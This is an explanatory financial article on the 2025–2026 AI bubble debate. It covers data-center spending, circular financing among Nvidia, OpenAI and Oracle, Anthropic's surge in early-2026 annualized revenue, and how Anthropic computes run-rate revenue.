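# Anthropic's early-2026 revenue surge and the AI bubble debate

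## Why people feared an AI bubble in fall 2025

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company that develops and sells access to AI models called Claude. Its best-known rival, OpenAI, makes ChatGPT. Early in 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew so quickly that it became major evidence in the public debate over whether the AI industry was in a bubble. The debate had intensified in fall 2025, when technology companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centers, the buildings full of specialized chips that run AI models, while customers were paying only a fraction of that for AI products.

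By October 2025, even people in the AI business were using the word "bubble." The journalist Derek Thompson (2025), in *Why AI Is Not a Bubble*, quotes Jeff Bezos of Amazon calling AI "an industrial bubble" and the chairman of OpenAI's board agreeing that there was one. Fortune (2025) reported that month that the International Monetary Fund and the Bank of England had both warned of a sharp fall in share prices. According to the think tank AEI, more than half of the fund managers in a Bank of America survey called AI stocks a bubble. In the fall, the Federal Reserve asked its market contacts what might shake the financial system within 12 to 18 months. Thirty percent named AI, according to *Fed survey* (2025), a summary by the accountants' association WICPA, but that was only about seven people, since the Fed had asked 23, by the count of the ABA Banking Journal (2025).

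Such talk is weak evidence, since investors mostly kept buying. Thompson cites an estimate that AI companies had produced more than 70 percent of the year's gains in US stocks. The reasons behind the talk matter more, and they are easier to follow if you know how money moves through the industry.

### Who pays whom

A business that builds software on Claude pays Anthropic by the token, a small unit of text that models read and write, while an office worker may pay OpenAI a flat monthly fee for ChatGPT. The model companies spend heavily on compute, the chip capacity needed to train and run models. They rent most of it from hyperscalers, the largest owners of data centers, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The hyperscalers buy the chips, especially the graphics processors (GPUs) that Nvidia designs. In *Should we worry about AI's circular deals?*, the economist Noah Smith (2025) gives the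 example of OpenAI, which pays Microsoft for compute, while Microsoft pays Nvidia for the hardware.

This chain is risky because a hyperscaler pays for the building and the chips upfront, as capital expenditure (spending on things that a company will use for years), and earns the money back slowly. Until customers pay enough to cover the cost, the rest has to come from shareholders, lenders, or an older business such as advertising or online retail. In 2025, much of the money in the chain came from these sources. In *Is It a Bubble?*, the investor Howard Marks (2025) notes that OpenAI had committed $1.4 trillion to other companies in the industry without ever having turned a profit, though OpenAI said it had ways to back out.

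### Two meanings of "bubble"

The phrase "AI bubble" covers two separate claims. One is that companies are building more AI infrastructure than its revenue can pay for. The other is that AI shares cost more than the companies' future profits justify. Marks makes a similar distinction between how companies in the industry behave and how investors behave towards it, and says he is unable to judge the companies.

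Either claim can be true without the other. Suppose a company spends $100 on a data center that will earn only $60. The company has overbuilt, but if its share price already accounts for the $40 loss, people who buy the shares today aren't overpaying. If the data center instead earns $150, the company built wisely, but its shares are still overpriced if buyers are paying as though it would earn $500.

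Something like the latter happened in the dot-com crash of 2000, at least to the companies that survived it. Amazon's revenue kept rising, from $2.76 billion in 2000 to $3.12 billion in 2001, but investors had paid for growth that no company could deliver. The example comes from an essay by the analysts Azeem Azhar and Nathan Warren in their newsletter, Exponential View (2025). Their numerical test for a bubble is that share values fall by half from their peak and stay down for at least five years, and that investment in the industry also falls by half. The test is clear, but it takes at least five years to apply.

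Overpriced shares are also hard to identify because a company's value today depends on assumptions about its future. In an example from Knowledge at Wharton, a company that will generate $100 of value in five years is worth about $62 today if investors discount the future at 10 percent a year. If it will instead generate $50 in ten years and the discount rate is 20 percent, it is worth about $8. Nobody in 2025 could say with much confidence which set of assumptions fitted AI.

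The two kinds of bubble reinforce each other. Falling share prices make it more expensive to raise money for construction, and if construction slows, its suppliers' sales fall.

### The case for a bubble

By November, the debate had become repetitive. In *Six reasons to think there's an AI bubble*, the journalists Lee and Thompson (2025) list the facts that skeptics kept citing and express doubts about several of them.

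The most obvious reason to fear a bubble was how much companies were spending. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and the database company Oracle made $106 billion of capital expenditures in a single quarter, almost 1.4 percent of US gross domestic product. That figure includes things like Amazon's warehouses, but AI accounted for a very large share. High spending is not necessarily overspending, but people who feared a bubble reasoned that American companies had overbuilt railroads in the nineteenth century and broadband networks in the 1990s, so they were probably overbuilding again.

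Another item concerns share prices, in this case the price of companies that had not yet gone public. Thinking Machines, a start-up led by a former OpenAI executive, Mira Murati, raised $2 billion before it had released a product. One investor who heard the pitch called it "the most absurd pitch meeting." Days after the company finally launched something, a programming tool, reports had it seeking another $5 billion at a valuation of $50 billion. This does look like froth. It says rather little about data centers, though: $2 billion is about 2 percent of what the five big companies spent in that one quarter. (Lee and Thompson also include a study by the research group METR that cast doubt on how much AI tools really help programmers.)

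The remaining arguments are about accounting and debt, and they take more explaining.

Skeptics pointed out that some of the spending did not appear on the technology companies' balance sheets because it went through special purpose vehicles, or SPVs. As Marks describes it, a company and its partners set up a separate entity, put in some of their own capital, and have the entity borrow the rest. Because the company does not hold a majority, it doesn't have to count the entity's debt as its own, even if it has operating control. The debt may be backed only by a tenant's promise to pay rent. In the summer of 2025, Meta reportedly sought about $29 billion for data centers from private lenders through such structures. If the data centers earn less than expected, part of the loss falls on the investors who funded the lenders, including pension funds and insurers. Lee and Thompson doubt that anyone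 meant to deceive, since the same companies were boasting to shareholders about their AI spending.

Off-balance-sheet commitments have since become very large. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* that by November 2026 the Federal Reserve counted about $3 trillion of AI commitments that big technology companies do not carry as debt. That total covers many kinds of leases, contracts and guarantees, so it is much broader than the SPVs people worried about a year earlier.

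Another concern was depreciation, the accounting practice of spreading the cost of equipment over its useful life. If a company spreads the cost of $60 billion of chips over six years, it records an expense of $10 billion a year. Over three years, the expense is $20 billion a year. The company has spent the same cash either way, but the longer schedule raises its reported profit by $10 billion in each of the first three years. If the chips are worthless after year three, the company still has $30 billion of cost to record and has to buy new chips.

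Hyperscalers were depreciating their chips over five or six years. Skeptics thought two or three more realistic, because Nvidia keeps bringing out better chips. Michael Burry, the investor who bet against American housing before the 2008 crash, estimated that the longer schedules would overstate industry profits by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028 (Nolan, 2025, *AI isn't a bubble—but it's showing warning signs*). That figure depends on how long chips stay useful. Lee and Thompson point out that Nvidia's A100 chip went on sale in 2020 and cloud companies were still renting it out five years later. This is real evidence against the shorter estimates, but they acknowledge that old chips find customers because compute is scarce. If demand cooled, hyperscalers might retire them early.

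Azhar and Warren add that chips and other short-lived assets made up only about a third of hyperscalers' capital expenditure. The rest went into buildings, power and cooling that last for decades. They also see a possible benefit in chips' short lives, because bad investments should become obvious quickly. A railroad company with a weak business, by contrast, could survive for years because its track lasted.

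Oracle worried people most because, unlike Google, Microsoft and Meta, it could not pay for most of its construction out of profits. It had just borrowed $18 billion for data centers, which took its total debt above $100 billion, and analysts at Morgan Stanley expected its debt including leases to reach roughly $300 billion by 2028. Oracle had $455 billion of contracted future revenue, but renting out Nvidia chips had not been very profitable so far. In one recent quarter it earned $125 million on $900 million of revenue from those rentals, a margin of 14 percent, compared with a gross margin of about 70 percent on its established services.

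The value of a contract also depends on whether the customer can pay. OpenAI had reportedly agreed to buy more than $300 billion of computing from Oracle. Michael Cembalest of JPMorgan, whom Thompson quotes, pointed out that OpenAI would be paying $60 billion a year that it did not yet earn, for facilities that Oracle had not yet built and that would use as much power as four nuclear plants produce. OpenAI was on track for about $13 billion of revenue in 2025. If Oracle's $455 billion in contracts includes the OpenAI deal, about two-thirds of that total depends on a single unprofitable customer.

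### Circular financing

The argument that got the most attention, and probably the most confused discussion, was about circular financing, in which a supplier invests in a customer that then spends the money on the supplier's products.

On September 22, 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI announced a letter of intent for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI brought at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems into use (OpenAI, 2025). The first gigawatt was due in the second half of 2026. The next day OpenAI named five new data center sites under its partnership with Oracle, which was buying billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for OpenAI's facilities. Nvidia's money could therefore, in principle, go to OpenAI, then to Oracle as rent, and then back to Nvidia for chips. Fortune (2025) reported within the week that the Nvidia deal had added to investors' existing unease about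 AI valuations.

In such a loop, Nvidia might buy $10 billion of OpenAI's shares, OpenAI would spend the money on rent, and the landlord would spend it on Nvidia chips. Nvidia would then report $10 billion of sales. It would have its cash back, minus the cost of making the chips, and would own a piece of OpenAI, so in effect it would have traded chips for shares. That trade would turn out well if OpenAI went on to earn plenty from its own customers and badly if it didn't, but Nvidia's revenue at the time would be the same either way.

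Smith distinguishes vendor financing from round-tripping, a fraud in which two companies secretly agree to buy from each other so that both can show investors some growth. Vendor financing is open, legal and common. Carmakers do it when they lend people money to buy their cars. It becomes a problem when the customers cannot repay the loans. In the 1990s the equipment makers Lucent and Nortel lent billions to young telecom companies, which spent the loans on Lucent and Nortel equipment before they had subscribers. The manufacturers booked the sales as revenue, but the money was their own, and the telecom companies defaulted on the loans.

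Besides misleading sales figures, Smith identifies a fear that the deals tie the companies' fortunes together. OpenAI made agreements with Nvidia, Oracle and the chipmakers AMD and Broadcom within a short time, and Lee and Thompson observe that each of the four gained tens of billions of dollars in market value on the day of its announcement. If OpenAI ran into trouble, all four could lose those gains at once. Anthropic was also part of this network of deals. Amazon had invested in it and rented it computing power, and Quartz describes a similar arrangement with Microsoft and Nvidia.

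Marks cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that circular deals would supply 15 percent of Nvidia's sales in 2026. Losing those sales would hurt, but the other 85 percent would come from customers that Nvidia was not financing. Defenders also gave business reasons for the deals. AEI argues that part-ownership lets companies share risks and profits while they work out which AI businesses are profitable. The research firm Morningstar concedes that Nvidia could press OpenAI to take extra chips to rescue a weak quarter, but doubts that it does so, because such tactics usually end badly for chipmakers.

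Nvidia did not invest the $100 billion it had pledged to OpenAI. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in February 2026 that the pledge was "never a commitment" (Wu and Lichtenberg, *Pledge to invest $100 billion in OpenAI was ‘never a commitment’*, 2026). A month later he said an investment of that size was "probably not in the cards," citing OpenAI's plan to go public (Bloomberg, *Nvidia CEO Huang Rules Out $100 Billion OpenAI Investment*, 2026). Nvidia invested $30 billion as part of a $110 billion round that included $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion from the Japanese investment company SoftBank (Gizmodo, *The $100 Billion OpenAI-Nvidia Deal Is Not Happening*).

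The loop that frightened people in September 2025 was mostly an announcement, so some of the fear was about money that never moved. But share prices had risen on announcements too, and circular financing continued. In August 2026, DW's *AI ecosystem's 'circular' investment* (2026) discussed reports that Nvidia might guarantee almost $250 billion for an OpenAI data center project. *Is there an AI bubble?* (Francis, 2026), which tracks such deals, puts the guarantee Nvidia eventually signed at $105 billion. In November, the European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) still warned that circular financing made it hard to tell how much underlying demand there was.

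### The replies

Many people disagreed with the skeptics at the time, Azhar most systematically. The Exponential View essay distinguishes a bubble from a boom. The two can look the same early on, but in a boom, revenue and profits eventually catch up with the optimism. Azhar and Warren built five gauges to tell which one AI was in, and colored each green, amber or red by comparison with earlier manias. The gauges measure investment as a share of the economy, investment relative to revenue, revenue growth, share valuations, and funding quality. Azhar calls it a boom if no more than one gauge is red. Two red gauges call for caution, and three indicate a bubble.

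The gauge comparing investment with revenue was the worrying one from the start. Azhar and Warren compared about $370 billion of spending on data centers in 2025 with roughly $60 billion of revenue from generative AI. That is a ratio of six to one, compared with just under four to one in the telecom boom. In September they rated the gauge amber, close to red. By mid-November it was red, Nolan reports, partly because Azhar had switched from forecasts to actual figures for the previous 12 months. The ratio is uncertain because there is no agreed definition of AI revenue. Morgan Stanley's estimate for 2025 was $153 billion, which would lower the ratio to about two and a half to one. Some benefits also never show up as AI sales, as when Meta uses AI to improve its advertising.

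The verdict stayed at "boom" because revenue was growing so fast. Azhar and Warren estimated that it was doubling every year, whereas railroad revenue before the crash of 1873 had taken about three years to double and telecom revenue in the late 1990s more than four. Revenue growth is a sensible measure, but relying on it made Azhar's answer to the skeptics conditional. The industry was spending six times its revenue, which was tolerable as long as revenue kept doubling.

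Another reply was that cash flow, not debt, was funding the investment, as analysts told Fortune in October 2025. This was largely true of the largest tech companies, but becoming less so. Exponential View found that hyperscalers spent 44 percent of their operating cash flow on capital expenditure in 2021 and 68 percent in 2024, and the share was still rising. Marks quotes Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, who distinguishes healthy from unhealthy behavior. Microsoft, Amazon and Google already have the customers and the cash, so they can survive a mistake. Luria's example of unhealthy behavior is a start-up that borrows to build data centers for another start-up while both are losing money.

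Supporters also said that demand was plainly there. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said of new data center capacity that "as fast as we put the capacity in, it's being consumed." The telecom boom, by contrast, ended with millions of miles of unused fiber in the ground. But full data centers are weaker evidence of demand than they seem, because a model company can fill them by renting compute with its investors' money, whether or not its customers are paying the full cost.

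The bulls had a fairly good case on share prices. The companies in the Nasdaq index were trading at about 32 times their yearly earnings, compared with about 72 times at the dot-com peak. Marks adds that the established AI companies had large profits, unlike many of the internet companies of 1999. But companies could still be overbuilding even if their share prices were reasonable.

Some commentators agreed that AI was a bubble but were not especially bothered by it. *The Benefits of Bubbles*, published in the business newsletter Stratechery, argues that the AI bubble will almost certainly pop, but that bubbles are useful because they lead investors to fund infrastructure that patient investors never would. Marks agrees about the benefits but does not want to be one of the investors who pay for them.

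The dispute was mostly about how fast revenue could grow. Oracle can carry its debt if OpenAI pays its bills, and OpenAI can pay them if its own customers spend enough. The value of Nvidia's stakes in its customers, and of aging chips, depends on that spending too. The skeptics expected it to fall short. In *‘Yes, AI Is a Bubble. There Is No Question.’*, Thompson (2026) recalls believing that spending was rising faster than revenue could possibly match, and being very certain of a bubble for that reason alone. *It still doesn’t look like there’s an AI bubble* (2026), from Lee's newsletter Understanding AI, attributes a narrower belief to the skeptics, that companies as large as OpenAI and Anthropic could not grow as quickly as they forecast, which meant more than doubling revenue in 2026 for OpenAI and tripling it for Anthropic. The two beliefs differ because a model company can beat its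 own forecast even in a year when industry spending rises by more than industry revenue.

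## The March 2026 argument that Anthropic's growth answered the fear

On March 16, 2026, Timothy B. Lee argued in Understanding AI that Anthropic's growth had already made the skeptics' doubts outdated. In the fall, skeptics had doubted that the company could triple its revenue in a year. Its annualized revenue, roughly a month's revenue multiplied by 12, had since risen from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $19 billion about two months later. If it stayed at that level, the company would triple its revenue without any further growth.

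Derek Thompson and other commentators also changed their minds that month. Stratechery had expected the bubble to pop but dropped that view in *Agents Over Bubbles* (2026), though it joked that such a change of mind might be the best evidence yet of a bubble. Lee's version of the argument is the easiest to check because it depends on only a few figures.

### The forecasts

Lee measured the surge against two internal forecasts from 2025. Anthropic expected its revenue to grow from $4.7 billion in 2025 to more than $15 billion in 2026, and OpenAI expected growth from $13 billion to $30 billion. Both forecasts match projections that the technology news site The Information obtained and other outlets repeated.

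The OpenAI figures come from projections made in the third quarter of 2025, which The Information reported mainly for what they showed about costs. The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion* breaks down the $30 billion in revenue projected for 2026: about $20 billion from ChatGPT, $5 billion from developers paying for direct access to the models, $3 billion from AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own), and $2 billion from new products and free users. OpenAI had raised its 2026 forecast from the $25.6 billion it projected in 2024, according to The Information.

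The $15 billion that Lee describes as what Anthropic "expected" was a high benchmark. When The Information reported the projections in November 2025, it called them the company's "most optimistic" forecasts, which Anthropic had raised that summer. The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* lists them as $15.2 billion for 2026, $38.9 billion for 2027 and $70 billion for 2028.

In October 2025, The Japan Times (2025) reported that Anthropic was also aiming for annualized revenue of $9 billion by the end of 2025, with a base case of $20 billion and a best case of $26 billion for the end of 2026. The 2026 targets describe the pace of revenue in December, while the $15.2 billion forecast is for revenue over the whole year. If annualized revenue grew by a steady percentage each month from $9 billion, total revenue for 2026 would be about $13.8 billion in the base case and about $16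 billion in the best case. The $15.2 billion forecast falls between the two, closer to the best case.

By the time Lee wrote, Anthropic had replaced the forecast. According to *Anthropic hikes 2026 revenue forecast 20%, The Information reports* (Dey, 2026), news came out on January 27, 2026, that the company projected as much as $18 billion in revenue for 2026 and $55 billion for 2027.

| Anthropic's projection | For 2025 | For 2026 | Reported by |
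|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, most optimistic case, summer 2025 | $4.7 billion | $15.2 billion | The Decoder |
| Annualized revenue at year's end, base case | $9 billion | $20 billion | The Japan Times |
| Annualized revenue at year's end, best case | $9 billion | $26 billion | The Japan Times |
| Revenue, high figure, January 2026 | – | $18 billion | The Information |

The older forecast is still the right one for judging what skeptics said in the fall, since it is the one they doubted. They had some warning, though, because Stephanie Palazzolo and Amir Efrati of The Information had made a smaller version of Lee's argument in the summer of 2025. Anthropic began that year projecting 2025 revenue of $2 billion in its base case and $4 billion in its optimistic case. By summer its annualized revenue had grown from about $1 billion to more than $4 billion, and the two journalists concluded that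 it was time to take both companies' projections seriously.

### From $9 billion to $19 billion

Anthropic's annualized revenue was $9 billion at the end of 2025, a figure the company later confirmed in a statement that Willison (2026) quotes. On February 12, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised $30 billion from investors and put its annualized revenue at $14 billion. In early March, Bloomberg reported that the figure had passed $19 billion. That last number is a little less certain than the other two because it came from unnamed sources, according to *Anthropic More Than Doubled Its Revenue to Nearly $20 Billion* (Small, 2026).

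Anthropic's annualized revenue grew from $9 billion to $19 billion in two months, an average of about 45 percent a month. The company said in February that its annualized revenue had grown more than tenfold in each of the past three years, but tenfold growth in a year takes only about 21 percent a month. Its own optimistic forecast of $15.2 billion in revenue for 2026 required something like 8.5 percent a month from a starting pace of $9 billion. At that rate, reaching $19 billion would have taken about nine months.

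It had also nearly reached its base-case target for December 2026, ten months early.

Growth seems to have sped up within those two months, since the rise from $14 billion to $19 billion took only two or three weeks. But a few days' error in either date would change the rate a lot, and the $14 billion figure may already have been out of date when Anthropic announced it.

In a March 2026 court filing, Anthropic's chief financial officer put revenue at more than "$5 billion to date." That figure covered 2023 to December 2025, before the surge, but Reuters, in an article quoted on Hacker News by latinodev, thought it was hard to reconcile with a run rate of $19 billion. The surge also appeared in recorded revenue, which was $4.73 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to documents described by Fortune (2026) in August. Anthropic had forecast that much for the whole of 2025.

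Lee's claim that Anthropic would beat $15 billion can be checked with simple arithmetic. Annualized revenue of $19 billion is $1.58 billion a month, which would bring in $15.8 billion from March to December. January and February would add about $2.2 billion if revenue rose smoothly. With those months included, Anthropic would still have earned $15.2 billion even if monthly revenue had dropped by 18 percent in March and stayed there.

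The result is much less dramatic when compared with the January forecast. The $15.8 billion and the $2.2 billion add up to $18 billion, the high figure Anthropic had by then given for the year. With no further growth, Anthropic would only have matched that forecast.

### The argument in steps

Lee restated the argument three days later, in *How to think about AI company finances* (2026). AI companies were investing so much in data centers because demand for their services was surging, he wrote, and demand would probably keep growing for the next couple of years. Put together with the figures from the first article, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

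1. People feared a bubble because they doubted that companies as large as OpenAI and Anthropic could grow as fast as they forecast.
2. Anthropic's annualized revenue doubled in about two months, enough to beat its fall forecast for 2026 without any more growth.
3. So an AI company of this size can grow as fast as the forecasts require.
4. Demand will probably go on growing for the next couple of years.
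5. Demand is healthy across the industry, even though no other company has matched Anthropic.
6. Demand that grows in this way will bring in enough revenue to pay for the data centers.
7. So there is no obvious AI bubble.

Lee doesn't explicitly state the sixth step in his summary, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it. The conclusion is about overbuilding, not share prices.

The strongest part of the argument is its claim that such large companies can grow this quickly. There were good historical reasons to doubt this. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI looked for American companies that had gone from $10 billion to $100 billion in yearly sales, as OpenAI was proposing to do in about three years. It found only seven in the past fifty years that had done so within a decade, The Decoder reports, and the fastest, Tesla and Meta, took seven years. Ten months later, Josh You and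 Lynette Bye of Epoch AI wrote in *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic were growing about as fast as any company of their size ever had, or faster.

Anthropic's growth from $9 billion to $19 billion refuted the claim that such growth couldn't happen, but it did not show that Anthropic or OpenAI could meet the forecasts that justified the largest data center contracts. Those forecasts ran to 2028 and beyond, and called for $70 billion at Anthropic and about $100 billion at OpenAI.

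The surge also did not address every concern that Lee and Thompson had collected in November. More revenue makes the debts and the aging chips less dangerous, but it does not explain the $50 billion valuation that Thinking Machines was reportedly seeking.

### Whether the growth would last

Lee pointed out that Anthropic had not yet earned $19 billion, and he predicted that it would pass $15 billion if customers kept spending at the same rate. In March 2026, it was not certain that they would. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had just declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company pressed for limits on the military's use of its models for surveillance and autonomous weapons. As Small reports, the designation cut off sales to the US government and to some other firms, and nobody knew yet how much business Anthropic would lose.

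A more general worry was that Anthropic had found one very good market and would soon saturate it. In late 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI released agents that were much better at writing software, and programmers quickly adopted them. The investor Paul Kedrosky raised with Thompson the possibility of a "sugar high," in which revenue surges while software engineers adopt the tools, then grows much more slowly once most of them have.

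OpenAI's earlier growth is a precedent for this. Before ChatGPT, the company earned at most tens of millions of dollars a year from GPT-3. ChatGPT and GPT-4 then raised its annualized revenue more than tenfold, to $1 billion in 2023, before growth slowed to a tripling in 2024. You and Bye think coding agents may have followed the same pattern, crossing a threshold of usefulness around the release of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 model in late 2025. If so, future growth depends on whether there are more thresholds to cross, such as handling much larger projects or office work outside programming.

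Slower growth of that kind would hardly be a disaster. Tripling revenue in a year would still be a historic pace, and Anthropic's forecast for 2026 required about that much. Nobody could have expected the pace of January and February to last, because at 45 percent a month, annualized revenue would have reached about $800 billion by the end of 2026.

The problem would be worse if the boom itself created some of the demand. Lee and Thompson quote the investor Paul Graham, who sold a company to Yahoo in 1998 and saw how its revenue grew. Investors impressed by Yahoo's sales put money into internet start-ups, which spent it on Yahoo advertisements, and Yahoo's sales rose again. Graham calls this a "de facto Ponzi scheme." Yahoo's revenue was real and growing fast, but it was a poor guide to what customers would pay once investors lost interest.

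Part of Anthropic's revenue was open to the same suspicion. Cursor, a start-up that sells a programming tool built on other companies' models, was one of Anthropic's important customers in 2025. Palazzolo and Efrati thought Cursor's profit margins were probably poor, and reported that the start-up was trying to stop depending on Anthropic. How much this matters depends on who else was paying Anthropic, which can't be determined from the doubling of revenue alone.

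### Anthropic and the rest of the industry

Lee conceded that other AI companies had not enjoyed "the same meteoric growth." Fortune (2026) reported in February that OpenAI's annualized revenue had topped $20 billion in 2025, up from roughly $6 billion a year earlier, according to its chief financial officer. If it had stayed at $20 billion, OpenAI would have earned a third less in 2026 than the $30 billion it forecast. To meet that forecast, it needed to grow by between 6 and 7 percent a month and finish the year at a pace of about $43 billion. That growth would be slower than in 2025, so the forecast looked reasonable. But OpenAI still needed to grow to meet its forecast, whereas Anthropic had already grown enough to meet its fall forecast.

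Thompson writes that OpenAI had reportedly been adding $1 billion of annualized revenue every week, which is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's later findings. By You and Bye's figures, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue rose from about $30 billion at the start of the year to about $55 billion at the end of March. Anthropic's rise from $9 billion to around $30 billion accounts for about $21 billion of that, leaving about $4 billion for OpenAI over the quarter, or roughly $0.3 billion a week. You and Bye warn against taking calculations like this literally, because the dates are uncertain and the two companies count sales through cloud platforms differently. Even so, Anthropic seems to account for most of the acceleration in early 2026.

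Anthropic's growth can't have come mainly from taking customers from OpenAI, which would have left the industry with no more money to pay for data centers. Anthropic was catching up with OpenAI, but OpenAI was not shrinking, and the two companies' combined revenue nearly doubled in three months. That total had also tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025.

There was less evidence from companies other than Anthropic and OpenAI. By Epoch AI's count, every other company that mainly develops models was earning less than $1 billion a year. Thompson mentions the payments firm Stripe, which said that the AI companies using its service were growing faster than any earlier generation of start-ups. This is encouraging, but some of those companies were probably passing much of their revenue on to Anthropic or OpenAI, as Cursor did, and adding that revenue to the total would count the same money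 twice.

### Revenue and cost

The argument needed the most additional evidence for its claim that strong demand meant data centers would pay for themselves. In March 2026, JPMorgan's Michael Cembalest forecast more than $700 billion of private spending on AI that year. OpenAI and Anthropic together had forecast about $45 billion of revenue. Nobody expected one year's sales to cover one year's construction, but even if Anthropic beat its forecast by $10 billion, the extra revenue would equal less than 1.5 percent of the year's spending.

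Faster growth also had not brought either company closer to covering its own costs. When Anthropic raised its 2026 revenue forecast to $18 billion, it also delayed the year it expected to start taking in more cash than it spent from 2027 to 2028, because the costs of training and running its models were rising faster than revenue (The Information). In 2025, OpenAI had similarly raised its 2030 revenue projection by about 15 percent, to $200 billion, and added about $80 billion to its expected cash burn through 2029.

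Several of Lee's readers asked why the companies were losing so much money if there was so much demand. In the follow-up article, he answered that start-ups commonly lose more each year while they expand, and that growing losses don't necessarily lead to bankruptcy. He allowed that OpenAI and Anthropic could fail, or could survive without ever earning their investors a decent return. This is a sensible answer about the two companies, but it concedes more than it appears to, because an infrastructure bubble also produces disappointing returns for investors.

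Kedrosky had not changed his mind in March. He considered AI a very important technology but still called it a bubble, because people can overbuild something useful. He says each railroad company in the nineteenth century expected to be one of the few survivors and was willing to build unprofitable track until then. He hears the same reasoning from AI companies today. It would lead them to build too much even if they were all right about the market's eventual size, since they can't all win the share they are building for. Kedrosky says the railroads' owners eventually abandoned roughly half of the track laid in the peak periods of the mid-nineteenth century, and in 1900 railroads still made up about 62 percent of the value of the American stock market.

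## How annualized revenue is calculated

A month's revenue multiplied by 12 is a fair approximation of the $19 billion in Lee's argument. Anthropic's actual method has two parts, because some customers pay for what they use and others pay a flat monthly fee. Anthropic annualizes each kind of revenue separately and adds the results:

annualized revenue = 13 × (usage charges over the last 28 days) + 12 × (one month's subscription charges)

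Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews published the formula in the spring, and the programmer Willison (2026) quotes the passage. Kwok's source was anonymous, but Anthropic later described the same 28-day and one-month periods in its IPO documents, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

Suppose a company bills $100 million for usage over 28 days and collects $25 million in subscriptions in a month. The usage comes to $1.3 billion a year and the subscriptions to $300 million, for annualized revenue of $1.6 billion. Anthropic's split is similar. Usage brought in 79 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 and subscriptions 21 percent, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra.

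Using 28 days makes the usage figure steadier than using calendar months, which vary in length. Any 28-day period contains four of each weekday, so an extra weekend can't distort the figure, and 13 such periods add up to 364 days. A company with constant usage of $10 million a day earns $3.65 billion a year, but multiplying its monthly revenue by 12 gives $3.72 billion for January and $3.36 billion for February. Anthropic's formula gives $3.64 billion.

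Journalists often call the result "annual recurring revenue," or ARR, which makes it sound more secure than it is. The term suits a software company whose customers have signed contracts for the year. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from usage charges, which fall as soon as customers use Claude less. According to Sacra, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue not yet recorded at the end of September 2026, about a sixth of the annualized revenue the company announced for the end of October.

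Anthropic cautions in its filing that it calculates annualized revenue from internal data that no outside party has verified. The figure is not a forecast or revenue under GAAP, the accounting rules that American companies follow. Actual revenue may "differ materially," in EconoTimes' paraphrase.

These warnings don't mean the figures are made up. The technology analyst Evans (2026) points out that inventing them would be securities fraud, and Anthropic was giving them to investors who had just put in tens of billions of dollars. But an honest annualized figure can give a poor idea of how much a company earns.

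### Fast growth and unusual months

Annualized revenue equals a year's revenue only if monthly revenue stays the same. The table below shows how the two differ when monthly revenue changes, using a company that earned $1 billion in its latest month and therefore has annualized revenue of $12 billion. Each row assumes that revenue changes by the same percentage every month.

| Monthly change | Revenue over the past 12 months | Revenue over the next 12 months |
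|---|---|---|
| −5% | $16.2 billion | $8.7 billion |
| 0% | $12.0 billion | $12.0 billion |
| 5% | $9.3 billion | $16.7 billion |
| 10% | $7.5 billion | $23.5 billion |
| 20% | $5.3 billion | $47.5 billion |

All five companies would announce the same annualized revenue of $12 billion. The one growing by 20 percent a month took in less than half of that over the past year, and will take in almost four times $12 billion over the next year if it keeps growing at that rate. You can't tell from a single annualized figure which row a company is in.

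Anthropic's growth in 2025 was close to that in the bottom row. Its annualized revenue rose from $1 billion to $9 billion, or about 20 percent a month, while its reported revenue for the year was $4.585 billion, about half the year-end annualized figure. Growth alone explains the gap, since the $9 billion reflects the pace of revenue at the end of the year rather than what Anthropic earned during it. Steady growth would have produced slightly less revenue, about $4 billion. The gap had widened by the end of February 2026, when annualized revenue was $19 billion, nearly three times the roughly $7 billion Anthropic had earned over the previous 12 months.

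OpenAI's figures have the same gap. In October 2026 it expected revenue of about $35 billion for the whole year and annualized revenue of about $70 billion by the end of it. These figures come from a Bloomberg report, as summarized by the Chinese financial journalist 董 (2026) in *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏”*. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, told Bloomberg that studying ARR was like studying a kindergartner's report card.

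The measure's other weakness is that it magnifies accidental spending. In May 2026 an AI consultant told Axios that a client had spent $500 million in a single month after failing to limit its employees' use of Claude. Willison notes that multiplying this by 12 would add $6 billion to annualized revenue. Anthropic's formula multiplies usage revenue by 13, so the increase could be $6.5 billion.

Anthropic announced annualized revenue of $47 billion that month. If the client's whole half-billion-dollar bill fell within the 28 days used to calculate that figure, one company's mistake contributed $6.5 billion, or about 14 percent. The same bill would be only about 4 percent of Anthropic's reported revenue for the second quarter. Once the client set a limit, the $6.5 billion would disappear from the annualized figure, although Anthropic would have lost only the client's future overspending. The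 story is anonymous and secondhand, and the consultant did not name the month, so it illustrates the risk but is not a basis for correcting the $47 billion.

A similar mistake could in principle also have inflated the $19 billion figure. The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Posts $19B in Revenue as Talks With the Pentagon Resume* relays Bloomberg's report that the programming tool Claude Code drove much of the growth, and businesses had little experience budgeting for such tools. But Anthropic's next figure, more than $30 billion on April 6, was based on a later 28-day period that did not overlap with the one used for the $19 billion, so a one-time bill in February could not have contributed to it.

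### The $5 billion court declaration

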